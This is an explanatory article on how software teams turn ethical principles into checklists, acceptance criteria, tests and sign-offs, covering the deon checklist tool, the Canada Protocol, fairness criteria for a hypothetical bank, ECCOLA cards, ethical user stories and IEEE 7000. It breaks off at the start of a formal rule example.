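# Ethics Checklists in Software Engineering: Turning Ethical Principles into Tests and Sign-off Items

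## What is an ethics checklist, and why did software teams adopt it?

An ethics checklist is a list of questions or tasks about ethical matters that a team works through during a project. For example, a software team might check whether it can delete a person's data on request, or whether a model makes more mistakes about some groups of users than about others. The engineers and data scientists who build the system usually complete the checklist.

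Unlike a checklist, which a team fills in, a code of ethics states values and duties for a whole profession or company. One example is the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. Checklists for data projects were in circulation by 2015 and multiplied from 2018, largely because engineers by then had many codes and principles but little idea how to apply them.

### Agreement on words

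In the late 2010s, governments, companies and professional bodies published many sets of ethical principles for AI. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) collected 84 such documents, 88% of them from after 2016, and grouped their values under eleven headings. No value appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

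That is a fair amount of agreement, but much of it is agreement on words. The documents differed on what a principle means, why it matters, which issues and people it covers, and how to carry it out. Take transparency. An engineer who wanted to comply might publish the source code, describe how the system uses data, list its limitations or disclose who invested in it, depending on which document was on the desk. Principles could also collide. Larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, while privacy calls for giving people more control over their data, and Jobin and colleagues found no clear guidance on how to settle such conflicts. Only three of the 84 documents addressed developers or designers in particular. (Another 27 addressed several audiences at once, so engineers may have been among the intended readers of those too.)

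Researchers call this the gap between principles and practice. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a "what" without a "how", and cites interviews at five companies where developers knew that ethics might matter but had no tools from their employers for acting on it. In March 2019, Ipsos Mori surveyed over 1,000 technology professionals for the British think tank Doteveryone, which reported that 78% wanted practical resources for thinking about the effects of their products. Wanting such resources does not mean they would use them. The problem still appears in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026), which begins with an engineer who knows that fairness matters but does not know how to design for it.

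There are other explanations, and a checklist would not address all of them. One is lack of training. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) summarises a survey of AI engineers and lawmakers in 20 countries, which found that most recognised the core principles but few practitioners had any formal education in ethics. Another is pressure of work, and a checklist doesn't give developers more time. According to surveys cited in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), AI developers generally understand at least some of the ethical implications of what they build, but report pressure to put performance and innovation first.

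*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) goes further and disputes the idea of a gap between principles and practice. It draws on interviews with 14 people involved with AI systems for combating human trafficking, a field where commitment to the cause is strong and a lack of good intentions cannot explain much. It argues that people work out what a principle means during a project, as they choose data, labels and proxies, and that these choices are often treated as purely technical. For example, developers have used some features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, although the same features occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. Choosing such a feature is an ethical decision, but it may never be discussed as one. Fourteen interviews in one unusual field cannot establish how common this is. If it is common, a checklist will help mainly with problems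 that its writers had already recognised as ethical.

### From a principle to a release gate

It takes several steps to turn a value into a reason someone can use to hold back a piece of software. The table shows these steps for privacy in an imaginary gym's booking app.

| Term | Meaning | In the gym's app |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A general statement of a value that names no specific action | "We respect our members' privacy." |
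| Requirement | A statement of what a particular system or team must do | The app must let members who leave have their personal data deleted. |
| Acceptance criterion | A condition, worded so that someone can check it, that must hold before a piece of work counts as done | Seven days after a deletion request, the member's name and email address appear nowhere in the database. |
| Automated test | A program that checks a system's behaviour and returns pass or fail without human judgement at that moment | A script invents a member, requests deletion, moves the clock on seven days, searches the database and fails if it finds the name. |
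| Sign-off | A named person's recorded approval that the team has dealt with an item | The manager enters her name and the date beside "We have told members which records we keep for tax." |
| Release gate | A point in development that work cannot pass until set tests or sign-offs are complete | The new version stays out of the app store until the script passes and the manager has signed. |

Turning an ethical principle into an acceptance criterion leaves out part of the principle. If a trainer at a gym gossips about a member's weight, the gym has failed to respect her privacy, even though its software still meets the acceptance criterion.

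A checklist can include items from several of these rows. For example, "Have we respected privacy?" is a principle phrased as a question, while "Can members have their data deleted?" is a requirement. A checklist doesn't necessarily come with a sign-off or a release gate, and without them a team can leave every box empty and still ship the product.

### "Of Oaths and Checklists"

In early 2018, data scientists favoured oaths and codes as the remedy for ethical problems. On 6 February, participants at the Data for Good Exchange worked on a code of ethics for the field. DJ Patil, who had been Chief Data Scientist of the United States under President Obama, called the meeting the field's "Constitutional Convention", according to *a hippocratic oath for data science* (Eubanks, 2018). The same year, a committee of the US National Academies offered a Data Science Oath alongside a modern version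 of the physicians' oath, but its report, *Data Science for Undergraduates* (National Academies, 2018), called such oaths "necessary but not sufficient".

By July, Patil had become publicly sceptical of oaths. In *Of Oaths and Checklists*, an article for the technical publisher O'Reilly, Patil, Mason and Loukides (2018) identified four faults in them. People take an oath once, if at all, and then have no reason to keep it in mind. Its terms are too broad. For centuries, doctors who meant to do no harm killed patients with unwashed hands because they did not know that this was harmful. An oath can also provide cover for bad behaviour, since an organisation that has endorsed one can easily believe that it behaves well. Finally, an oath does little to connect principle with practice. Saying that researchers must obtain informed consent is much easier than obtaining it from the users of a large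 website.

Their alternative came from the surgeon Atul Gawande, whose book *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009) is about mistakes experts make despite knowing better. Everyone in an operating theatre knows to scrub before surgery and count the sponges before closing the wound, but people forget under stress. Patil and his co-authors concluded that having to tick a box after a step makes it hard to forget, and that a team uses a checklist at every procedure but would swear an oath only once.

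They offered thirteen questions for data projects, among them:

- Have we listed how this technology can be attacked or abused?
- Can we shut down this software in production if it is behaving badly?
- Do we have a plan to protect and secure user data?

A team should go over the list at the start, so that nothing on it comes as a late surprise, and again before each release. The three also wanted the list to be short. The British government's Data Ethics Workbook already had 46 open-ended questions, and they thought that requiring a substantive answer to each would keep developers from thinking about ethics. They argued that a plain "have we done this?" is harder to evade. They granted that the work behind a "yes" might be poor, but somebody has at least gone on record as having done it. *Data's day of reckoning*, their companion article for O'Reilly, made the list a release gate, so that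 a team does not move to the next stage until it has answered every question with a yes. It also gave a practical reason for using a checklist, which is that people forget principles when a deadline is close.

This is a good argument against relying on oaths, but a weaker one for checklists. The complaint about cover applies to both, because a completed form can reassure an organisation just as well as an oath can. The comparison with surgery is also flawed. Scrubbing is a known step with a known result, but a team can answer "Have we tested our training data to ensure it is fair and representative?" only if it knows what fair data would look like, and the published principles were vague on that point. At least one of the thirteen items also doesn't fit the authors' own description, since "What kind of user consent do we need to collect to use the data?" has no yes or no answer.

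They also left out half of Gawande's method, the checks that make people talk to each other. Communication Currents' *Check Yourself* (2010), a review of the book, recounts what Gawande learned from skyscraper builders, who keep two sets of checks. One covers the many small tasks that someone might skip. The other makes the experts in each trade meet and talk at set times, because no list can anticipate every problem. Surgical teams do something similar when everyone in the room says their name before an operation. Gawande explained in New Hampshire Public Radio's 2010 interview *Atul Gawande's 'Checklist' For Surgery Success* that people who have spoken once are much more likely to speak up later when they see something wrong.

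### Three uses of one list

A checklist, then, can do more than jog the memory, and it helps to separate three uses.

A checklist can work as a memory aid for people who know what to do but might forget it. The question about shutting down the software is an example, since the software either has an off switch or doesn't. This use is also the easiest to study, because researchers can count omissions and their consequences with and without the list. The best-known evidence for checklists, from operating theatres, is largely of this kind.

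A checklist used as a prompt for discussion helps people who do not yet know what to do. Fritzler (2015), writing for the Data Science for Social Good fellowship, included the question of whether data science is the right tool for the job, which a tick cannot usefully answer. Prégent and Grinbaum use their checklist only to prompt discussion. Groups of up to seven people take a realistic case and a deliberately incomplete list, which helps them get started, and then argue about which issues are serious. Success is harder to measure for this use, because it would mean that a team noticed something or changed a design when it otherwise would not have. The lessons Prégent and Grinbaum report come from pilot training sessions rather than finished products.

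As a record, the checklist serves people outside the team, such as a manager, an auditor or a customer's lawyer, who later want to know what the team considered and who approved it. Readers can judge the quality of this record. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) did so in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, using 73,922 answers that researchers gave on the mandatory checklist of EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. When researchers with main-track papers answered "no" and owed an explanation, 44.9% of the explanations were poor or in bad faith, often just a few words or nothing. The answers alone cannot show whether the questions made anyone think harder while doing the research.

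So neither good results from surgical checklists nor sloppy conference forms show whether a discussion prompt improves software. The three uses are easy to confuse because many lists aim at all of them. DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* gives three aims for deon, a tool that writes a checklist into a project's files: to keep teams from overlooking work, to provoke discussion and to have decisions documented. These aims can conflict. Short yes-or-no items help people remember but are poor at prompting discussion, and people who expect an auditor to read their answers may be less candid.

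### By principle or by stage

The early lists follow one of two plans, when they have a plan at all. (The thirteen questions of 2018 simply run from top to bottom.)

Some checklists are organized by project stage. Fritzler's list starts with choosing the project and building the team, then moves through data collection and analysis to implementation. The list in deon, which Boing Boing's *Customizable ethics checklists for Big Data researchers* (2018) brought to a wider public that October, runs from data collection to deployment. This order lets a team consider consent while it can still change how it collects data. The drawback is that questions about a single value are split across stages. In Fritzler's list, bias comes up under data collection and again under analysis, and no section brings the answers together to judge whether the system as a whole is fair.

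Other checklists are organised by principle. The British workbook has seven principles, as does the best-known European list, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). A group of experts drew up ALTAI for the European Commission in 2019 and 2020 and, as *The Only Way is Ethics* (2024) notes, adjusted it after a six-month pilot. Its seven headings include transparency, accountability, and privacy and data governance. The experts call these requirements, but by the definitions above they are principles, since none of them names an action. Organising a list by principle makes it easy to see when a team has ignored a value altogether, but the list is harder to use when the team starts from a concrete worry. Participants in early pilots run by Prégent and Grinbaum, who build on ALTAI's headings, had trouble deciding where an issue belonged. For instance, profiling employees' behaviour could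 go under privacy, fairness, transparency or human agency.

Morley and colleagues combined the two plans in a grid, with five principles down the side and seven stages of development along the top, from the business case to monitoring after launch. They then reviewed 425 sources, placed the available tools and methods in the cells, and found them very unevenly spread. Nearly all the tools meant to help a system do good belonged to the planning stages. By far the largest group was for explaining a model's decisions during testing, which the researchers attributed partly to explanation looking like a problem that mathematics can solve. They also warned developers against treating the grid as a form with one task per box.

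Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, found 121 attempts to put AI principles into effect, of which 28 were software, 26 were further guidelines and only six were checklists. However, a survey of tools summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report* (Volume 6, February 2022) found that checklists and questionnaires were the most common instruments for assessing a system's likely impact. The two findings are compatible because Tidjon and Khomh also counted laws, standards and training courses. Both counts cover what people had published, so they don't show how widely the checklists were used.

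## How does a command-line checklist generator work?

deon, the free program that writes a checklist into a project's files, is the work of Emily Miller and Peter Bull at DrivenData, an organisation that aims to bring data science to groups working for social good. Data Engineering Podcast's *Of Checklists, Ethics, and Data with Emily Miller and Peter Bull* (2018) presented it as a way to improve conversations about ethics within and between data teams. The name is an Ancient Greek word for duty. The program itself does very little, so most of what matters is in the questions it writes and the rules for choosing them.

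### Running the command

deon runs from the command line, which means that the user types an instruction into a text window instead of clicking a button. After installing it, the user goes to the project's folder and types:

```
deon -o ETHICS.md
```

Here `-o` stands for output, and `ETHICS.md` is the file deon will write. The ending `.md` marks it as Markdown, plain text with a few symbols for headings and lists. Each question in the file begins with an empty box, typed as two square brackets around a space. To tick the box, someone opens the file and replaces the space with an x. Teams usually keep such files under version control (software that logs every change), so the project's history shows who ticked a box and when.

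DrivenData recommends adding the checklist as the first step in a project. Deon creates `ETHICS.md`, or adds the list to the end if the file already exists. Appending is useful for a one-off analysis in a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes code, results and text, because the analyst can put the questions directly below the charts. But running the command twice leaves two copies of the list in the file, the second with all its boxes empty. With `-w`, deon overwrites the file instead, deleting any ticks and notes in it. No documented option merges new questions into a list that a team has already started.

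deon can write six formats: plain text, HTML, Markdown, R Markdown, reStructuredText and Jupyter notebooks. It picks the format from the ending of the file name. In a notebook, `-m` gives each question a cell of its own, which leaves room for an answer underneath. Without `-o`, deon prints the list on the screen, and `-f` sets the format.

### The 21 default questions

The default list has five stages and starts with four questions on data collection. They cover consent, bias in how the team gathers data, exposure of personal information, and whether the team will be able to test for bias later. The last two questions conflict, and the team has to resolve that itself. It can protect people by "not collecting information that isn't relevant for analysis", but to test a model for racial bias it generally needs to know people's race.

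The checklist has three questions about data storage, covering security, letting people have their information removed, and deleting data that is no longer needed. It has five about analysis, covering missing perspectives (such as those of affected communities), bias in the dataset, honest charts and statistics, using personal data only where the analysis needs it, and documenting the work well enough for someone to repeat it.

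The five modelling questions cover variables that stand in for race or another protected trait, fairness across groups, the choice of metric, explaining the model's decisions, and telling people about its limitations. The four deployment questions cover monitoring, redress for people harmed, switching the model off, and unintended uses.

Some questions require a team to do much more than others before it can honestly tick the box. The table sorts all 21 questions by what a "yes" requires.

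| What a "yes" requires | Questions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The team has considered, examined or discussed something | Collection bias; limiting exposure of personal data; preparing for later bias tests; missing perspectives; dataset bias; metric selection; redress | 7 |
| A plan or mechanism exists | Data security; right to be forgotten; data retention; monitoring and evaluation; roll back; unintended use | 6 |
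| Someone has run a test | Fairness across groups | 1 |
| The work meets some other condition | Informed consent; honest representation; privacy in analysis; auditability; proxy discrimination; explainability; communicating limitations | 7 |

A few questions could go in more than one row. For example, to satisfy the one on collection bias, the team must have considered the sources of bias and "taken steps to mitigate those".

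Only the question on fairness across groups explicitly requires a test, and the team chooses that test and decides how large a difference between groups to accept. A conversation is enough to answer many of the questions about whether the team has considered something. For example, a team that considered ways to expose less personal information but decided to change nothing can still truthfully answer yes.

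DrivenData deliberately words most checklist items as prompts for discussion among people acting in good faith. It explains that a general list cannot recommend a specific action, such as removing a particular variable from a model. It also tries to leave out anything that is simply good statistical practice.

Some of deon's wording is softer than in the article that inspired it. Patil and colleagues asked, "Do we have a mechanism for redress if people are harmed by the results?" In deon, the question is whether the team has "discussed with our organization a plan for response", so a team could arguably answer yes after a meeting that produced no plan. The wording on model drift, in which a model gets worse as real-world conditions diverge from the data it learned from, also became softer. Patil and colleagues asked whether the team tests and monitors for drift, and an older version of deon's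 list kept that question almost word for word. On the current list, testing for drift is only one example of what a monitoring plan might include. The new question is broader, since its other examples include human review of high-stakes decisions, but a team can answer yes before running any test.

### How a question gets onto the list

Anyone can propose a new question by editing the file that holds the list and submitting a pull request, which the project's maintainers can accept or reject. DrivenData wants items that a team can act on, and its guide for contributors rules out suggestions that are too vague, such as "do no harm", or too specific, such as "remove social security numbers from data". The proposer must justify the change and explain how the new item differs from related ones already on the list.

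The proposer must also supply a published example, from the press or an academic source, in which neglecting the principle led to concrete harm. An article about harm that might happen is not enough. DrivenData used to require ten thumbs-up from other users as well, but no longer does.

DrivenData's *Data ethics in the real world* pairs the default questions with real cases, including some in which people handled a trade-off well. Each entry is a one-sentence summary and a link. The sample entry in the contributors' guide describes how Facebook targeted advertisements using phone numbers that people had provided for two-factor authentication. An engineer would probably find this example more useful than another reminder to respect privacy, because it is easy to imagine a colleague suggesting the same thing.

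The rule about harm keeps speculative items off the list and gives the maintainers a firmer basis than taste for choosing questions. It also means the list will always be late, because a question can't be added until someone has suffered the harm and someone has published an account of it. A published case shows that a problem is real, but not that the question would have prevented it, since a team that read the question might have gone ahead anyway.

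### The Canada Protocol: choosing questions by vote

The Canada Protocol is an ethics checklist for AI in suicide prevention and mental health care. To choose its items, Mörch, Gupta and Mishara (2019), in *Canada Protocol*, relied on expert opinion. They gathered about 450 ethical challenges, biases and risks from published reports and articles, then removed duplicates and anything too technical or unrelated to mental health, which left 44 draft items. (The paper's counts vary slightly from page to page.)

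The researchers put the draft through a Delphi consultation, a method in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's combined answers and then answer again. In the first round, from April to June 2018, 16 experts chose whether to approve, exclude or modify each item and gave their reasons. An item stayed as it was if at least 80% wanted to keep it. If half or fewer did, the researchers could drop it, and they rewrote most of those in between. They kept 12 items more or less unchanged, rewrote 27 and dropped six. Eight of the experts checked the new wording in the second round. The published checklist has 38 items.

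The Canada Protocol's items also take more work to answer than deon's. Deon's question about deletion is whether the team has "a mechanism" through which people can request it, so a tick is a complete answer. The Canada Protocol requires the team to describe whether and how people can retrieve and erase all of their information, and to copy out the exact wording of its consent form. A false description takes more effort than a false tick and gives a reader something to check.

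The experts thought the checklist was relevant, giving it an average score of 4.06 out of 5, but most were uncertain whether people would use it. Three said AI developers would use it, none said they wouldn't, and 13 were uncertain. For researchers, seven said yes and nine were uncertain. For mental health professionals, two said yes, three said no and 11 were uncertain.

These experts were uncertain, but they did not necessarily expect failure, and they may not have been the best people to ask. All 16 specialised in some combination of technology with mental health or suicide prevention, so they may have known little about the habits of software teams. Mörch and colleagues suggested writing separate versions for different users and asking a larger group, with more computer engineers, whether the checklist was practical.

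An expert panel can add a question before anyone has suffered the harm it addresses. For example, the Canada Protocol covers the possibility that a user will form a relationship with the system, but deon's rules would require a published case before that item could be added. A panel vote is slower, though, and needs willing experts, while one person with a news article can propose a change to deon. Neither procedure includes testing a question on a real project to see whether it makes a difference.

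### A list for one project

DrivenData encourages teams to delete any of the 21 questions that don't apply, or mark them "N/A", and to write their own lists for concerns that a general list will miss.

A custom checklist is a file in YAML, a plain-text format that uses indentation to show what belongs to what. The file has a `title` and a list of `sections`. Each section has a `title`, a `section_id`, and a list of `lines`, which are the questions. Each line has a `line_id`, a `line_summary` of one to three words, and the full question under `line`.

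Suppose that the gym with the booking app now wants a model to predict which members are about to cancel, so that it can offer them a discount. Its list might look like this:

```yaml
title: Cancellation Model Checklist
sections:
  - title: Data
    section_id: A
    lines:
      - line_id: A.1
        line_summary: Health notes
        line: Have we kept trainers' notes on weight and injuries out of the training data?
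      - line_id: A.2
        line_summary: Former members
        line: When we delete a member's data, do we also delete it from our copies of the training data?
  - title: Use
    section_id: B
    lines:
      - line_id: B.1
        line_summary: Discounts
        line: Have we compared how often older and younger members get the discount?
      - line_id: B.2
        line_summary: Leaving
        line: Can members cancel in the same number of steps whatever the model predicts?
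```

If the team saves this as `gym.yml`, the following command writes the checklist:

```
deon -l gym.yml -o ETHICS.md
```

The `-l` option replaces the default list with the team's own. If `ETHICS.md` already contains the default questions, deon adds the gym's four questions below them, so a team that wants both lists can run the two commands one after the other.

The question about trainers' notes would probably be too specific for the default list, since it is much like the rejected example about social security numbers. Being specific helps the gym, because everyone on the team knows which notes the question means and someone can check the training data to answer it. But the staff have to think of the question first. A team that has never worried about health data will not write an item about it, and deon cannot check whether a custom list covers anything important.

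### What deon leaves to the team

The documentation describes nothing that deon does after it writes the file. Its options set the source of the questions, the format, the destination, whether to overwrite an existing file and how to lay out a notebook. No option reads the answers, counts the empty boxes, records a sign-off or blocks a release.

deon also comes with a badge, a small image that a team can display on its project's front page to encourage others to adopt the practice. The badge is a line of code to paste in, and the instructions do not require a completed list. A visitor who sees it learns that the team knows about deon, but can't tell from the badge whether anyone has answered the questions.

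Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, studied 27 AI ethics toolkits and cited deon in support of their criticism that toolkits aimed at engineers and data scientists treat ethics as the "practical, humdrum work" of writing engineering specifications and then meeting them. This description fits deon's form, a list of boxes in a file next to the code, better than it fits the questions. An engineer can't judge from "Have we considered the effects of optimizing for our defined metrics" when the work is finished, as they could from a specification. DrivenData writes that data scientists should not decide alone what is ethical, but the program can only produce the list, so it is up to the team to include anyone else in the discussion.

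### Maintenance and adoption

deon still works, but its development has been slow since 2020. According to piwheels' *deon*, a page that lists the package's releases, version 0.1.2 came out on 28 August 2018 and version 0.3.0 on 12 December 2020. In July 2026, version 0.3.0 was still the latest on PyPI, the main public index of Python software.

Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, recorded changes to deon's code repository as late as July 2024. By June 2026, DrivenData's website gave a new one-line command for running the program, which had not been on the repository's front page in March.

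Because of the long gap between releases, someone who follows the installation instructions today will probably get different questions from those on the website. The PyPI description of version 0.3.0 shows the older list, which has a separate question on drift and none on monitoring in general. A team that wants the current list can copy it from the site, or download the current YAML file and load it with `-l`. DrivenData could easily fix the mismatch, since changing the version number in one file starts an automatic release, according to its contributor guide.

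It is hard to tell how many teams use deon. In March 2025 the repository had 292 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, and 52 forks, which are copies made by other people. The *deon* page on Anaconda, another site that distributes the package, showed about 11,300 downloads in February 2026. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the current build gained 263 downloads, the build it had replaced gained 267, and version 0.2.2, out of date since 2020, gained 262. People have little reason to choose an obsolete version as often as the current one, so the most likely explanation is that automated systems were copying every file on the site. If so, few of the recent downloads came from data scientists looking for a checklist.

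Download counts can also be too low. Python's standard installer keeps a copy of what it downloads, so a second installation on the same computer may not count. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains that PyPI does not display download counts partly because they are so inaccurate.

Named users would be better evidence, but there are few to find. On the front page of deon's wiki, DrivenData invites organisations to explain how they customise the checklist and fit it into their work, but none are listed there. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Deon* (2024), an entry in a register of open-source projects that serve the public good, has "N/A" under organisations using it. Projects supply that information themselves, so "N/A" may mean only that nobody filled in the field.

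Wong and colleagues included deon in a sample limited to toolkits with some sign of use, such as appearing in practitioners' lists or ranking high in search results. They could not confirm how widely the toolkits were used. Teams may well be using deon in private projects, or copying its questions without installing it, and neither would appear in these figures.

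## How does a value become a requirement that can be checked?

Only one question on deon's list, about fairness across groups, calls for a test, and it leaves the team to choose the test and how much difference between groups is acceptable. Those two choices largely determine what "fair" will mean in the finished software. A team makes similar choices for every value it tries to build in, often without noticing.

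For example, a bank might want a model to recommend which loan applications to approve. Its published principles include "be fair" and "allow redress", which means giving people a way to get a wrong decision corrected. The table shows how each principle becomes something that a person or a program can check.

| Step | "Be fair" | "Allow redress" |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | We treat applicants fairly. | People can challenge our decisions. |
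| Concern in this system | The model may turn down women who would have repaid more often than men who would have repaid. | Someone refused because of a wrong record may have nobody to tell. |
| Requirement | The model must recommend approval for qualified women and qualified men at similar rates. | The bank must let refused applicants appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. |
| Acceptance criterion | In a test on past loans, the equal opportunity gap between women and men is at most five percentage points. | Applicants can appeal within 30 days. A loan officer who took no part in the refusal replies, with reasons, within ten working days. |
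| Test or evidence, with an owner | A script calculates the gap before each release. The head of data science answers for the result. | A monthly log shows the dates of every appeal and reply. The head of complaints answers for the log. |

The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the share of qualified people whom the model correctly approves.

### Who decides what

Each step down the table requires a decision that the step above leaves open. The bank's leadership chooses the principles, within the law. The concerns have to come from people who know how lending goes wrong, such as loan officers, debt advisers and past applicants. Engineers can say which concerns would show up in the data, but they have no special right to rank them. The requirement commits staff and money, so the product owner (the person who decides what the team builds) decides on it, with a lawyer's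 advice.

A data scientist will probably choose the figure of five percentage points if nobody else does, because it looks like a technical detail. Statistics can show how much the measured gap would vary by chance, but not how large a real gap the bank should tolerate. Someone who can defend that decision to a customer or a regulator should make it, and engineers can then write the test.

This division of labour is a judgement. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI and concluded that it remains unclear who in an organisation should use a given tool, and when.

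The bank's criteria have two weaknesses that are easy to miss. The bank knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them, so a test on past loans leaves out everyone it refused. If its loan officers used to turn away creditworthy women, those women are missing from the data. The second weakness is that an officer can meet the appeal criterion by rejecting every appeal within ten days. The bank could fix this by having someone outside the lending department re-examine a sample of rejected appeals.

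### Two other translations of "be fair"

The bank could instead require equal approval rates, so that the model recommends approval for the same share of women as of men. The argument for this is that the bank's definition of a qualified applicant reflects old disadvantages, such as lower pay and career breaks, which the bank should not pass on. If fewer women than men count as qualified in its records, the engineers will have to adjust the model, perhaps by setting a lower cut-off score for women, which the law may not allow. The bank would also lend to some people it expects to struggle with repayments, and a default would hurt them as well as the bank.

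The bank could instead require that two applications differing only in the applicant's sex get the same recommendation. The engineers would leave sex out of the model's inputs, and a tester could check the result by changing the applicant's sex and running the application again. This is close to what many people mean by equal treatment. But the model can pick up much of the same information from occupation or part-time work, and a bank that stops recording sex can no longer calculate the gap between women and men.

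All three versions are defensible, but they protect people against different harms, so a model can pass one test and fail another. The equal opportunity gap concerns qualified women whom the model turns down. Equal approval rates concern how often women get loans overall, and the swap test concerns an applicant who would have got the loan if she had been a man.

Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) write in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* that common definitions of fairness involve trade-offs that keep a system from satisfying all of them at once. They define a fairness requirement as explicit, specific to its context and verifiable. They looked for such requirements in 65 blog posts, reports and technical articles for practitioners, and drew 686 relevant passages from them. Practitioners seem to write far more about why fairness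 fails than about what would count as achieving it, since 231 of the passages dealt with the causes of violations and only 78 with what a fairness requirement is.

So the bank should record each criterion together with the reason for choosing it. An engineer who finds only "gap at most 5 points" in a file three years later can't tell whom the limit was meant to protect, or whether it still does.

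### Cards and user stories

Many software teams keep their requirements in a backlog, a ranked list of work to do. They often write each requirement as a user story, a sentence of the form "As a …, I want to …, so that …". *Making ethics practical* (Halme, Jantunen and colleagues, 2024) adapts this format into an "ethical user story". It has the usual acceptance criteria and one new field, the ethical reference, which names the guideline or tool that prompted the story.

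The bank's story about redress might read: "As a refused applicant, I want a loan officer to review the decision, so that I do not lose the loan because of a wrong record." The acceptance criteria would be the two deadlines in the table.

The questions behind such stories can come from ECCOLA, a deck of 21 cards in eight themes. The deck draws mainly on the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI and on guidelines by the engineering association IEEE (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2020). Each card explains why an issue matters, lists questions, gives a practical example and leaves room for notes. One question on the communication card is whether users know they are dealing with an AI system. At the start of each sprint, the team picks the cards that seem relevant. The cards contain no answers, so the team still has to write the requirement.

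Halme and colleagues give an example from a project on managing passenger flow in harbours. A passenger wants the system not to store data unnecessarily, "so that it can't be misused or stolen", and the ethical reference is ECCOLA's card on privacy and data. The acceptance criteria include following the GDPR, the European data protection law, and anonymising or destroying identifying data within the legal time frame. A tester could check the second criterion once a lawyer had supplied the number of days. The first covers a whole body of law, so the team would need a legal opinion to sign it off at the end of a sprint. The template has a field for acceptance criteria but doesn't ensure that they can be checked.

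The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of reusable practices for governing and building AI, includes ethical user stories. According to the catalogue, these stories let people trace a requirement back to its principle and forward to the software, but they are difficult to scale for larger projects.

Fairness also fits the user story format less well than redress does. A team can build an appeal form and mark the story as done, but the equal opportunity gap may widen whenever someone retrains the model. *Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories* (2021) treats ethical stories as non-functional requirements, which are qualities of a whole system, such as reliability, rather than single features. The team needs to test a quality like this again at every release.

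### What happened when teams tried them

Before designing ECCOLA, Vakkuri and colleagues had student teams use a method from business ethics called RESOLVEDD. The teams discussed ethics, but soon lost their commitment to the method when they no longer had to use it. In early 2019, 27 student teams tried the first versions of ECCOLA while developing ideas for autonomous shipping. Their notes showed that they had analysed ethical issues and changed their ideas as a result. But they found the method cumbersome, and picked out individual cards instead of following the fixed process in the instructions. The researchers therefore redesigned the cards so that each could be used on its own.

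That made the deck easier to use, but it also lets a team leave out the card it least wants to discuss. Only two people, both members of a blockchain team, took part in the trial in a working project. They used an adapted deck, averaging six cards per round of work, and said that it combined well with their usual way of working.

The research on ethical user stories covered 689 stories in three phases. In the first, 15 student teams wrote 298 stories for a real client. Nine teams had a few ECCOLA cards and six had none. The teams with cards focused on people's needs rather than technology in 61% of their stories, compared with 31% for the other teams. Security came up in 15% of the stories in both groups, even though one of the cards was about security. The cards seem to have changed the teams' point of view more than the topics they covered.

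In the second phase, 27 of the students wrote 137 stories about a hypothetical system. Evaluators judged 54 of these to be ethical user stories, after discussing the cases on which they disagreed. A story took 18 minutes to write on average, and the ethical ones did not seem to take longer than the rest. This is encouraging for teams worried about extra work, although the students reported their own times and the figure excludes the work of implementing the story.

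In the third phase, the harbour project, 51 people from industry and research attended three workshops and produced 367 notes. Eight university researchers working as developers on the project then turned the notes into 254 ethical user stories. This shows that people in industry can raise concerns that others can write up as requirements. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary team would write the stories itself. Halme and colleagues also leave open how companies rank such stories and whether they build them, so we don't know how many of the 254 led to changes in the harbour software.

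A related deck, the RE4AI guide, has cards with prompts for user stories. According to *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (2025), 40 computing students surveyed about the guide found it practical and good for raising awareness. The paper describes these methods' reliance on stakeholder panels as a costly bottleneck, and uses language models to draft the requirements. That could save a lot of time, but someone at the bank would still have to decide whether five points is acceptable.

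### A register of values

Teams usually use card decks and user stories after someone has decided to build the system. IEEE 7000, a standard approved in 2021, starts earlier. A team first describes how the system would operate and whom it would affect. It collects the values at stake, ranks them, and turns them into what the standard calls ethical value requirements. It then designs the system around the risk of failing to meet those requirements.

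At the bank, this might bring up dignity, a value that neither principle mentions. Applicants may feel humiliated by an unexplained refusal. The ethical value requirement could be that every refusal gives its main reason in plain language. One risk is that the software will produce the same vague sentence for everyone, so the design might include a monthly check of a sample of letters.

The team keeps a value register throughout. It records how the team prioritised features that serve a value against other features, and whether later checks confirmed the intended effect (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2022). If a value does not turn out as planned, or an unexpected one appears, the team can analyse the requirements again. A backlog is less suited to this because teams tend to forget a story once they have closed it.

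Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) add in *Value based Engineering with IEEE 7000* that the process depends on conditions in the organisation, including time and autonomy for developers. They also want companies to merge the value requirements into the ordinary product plan, presumably because a separate ethics plan is easy to postpone.

There is little public evidence from companies. WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* reports that BMW and UNICEF have successfully tested the standard and that a related UNICEF project for young people in Africa won an award in 2023. But Spiekermann, who helped develop the standard, is a professor at that university, and the award does not show which requirements the process produced or how the project would have differed without that process.

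### Rules that a computer can compare

Everything so far is in ordinary language, so a contradiction between two requirements may go unnoticed until the software is running. One way round this is to write the requirements in a small formal language. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe such a process for what they call SLEEC requirements, after the initials of the five kinds of norm. A SLEEC rule states what must happen when an event occurs, how soon, and in which circumstances something else should happen instead. The bank's appeal procedure could look like this:

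```
when AppealReceived then SendDecision within 10 days
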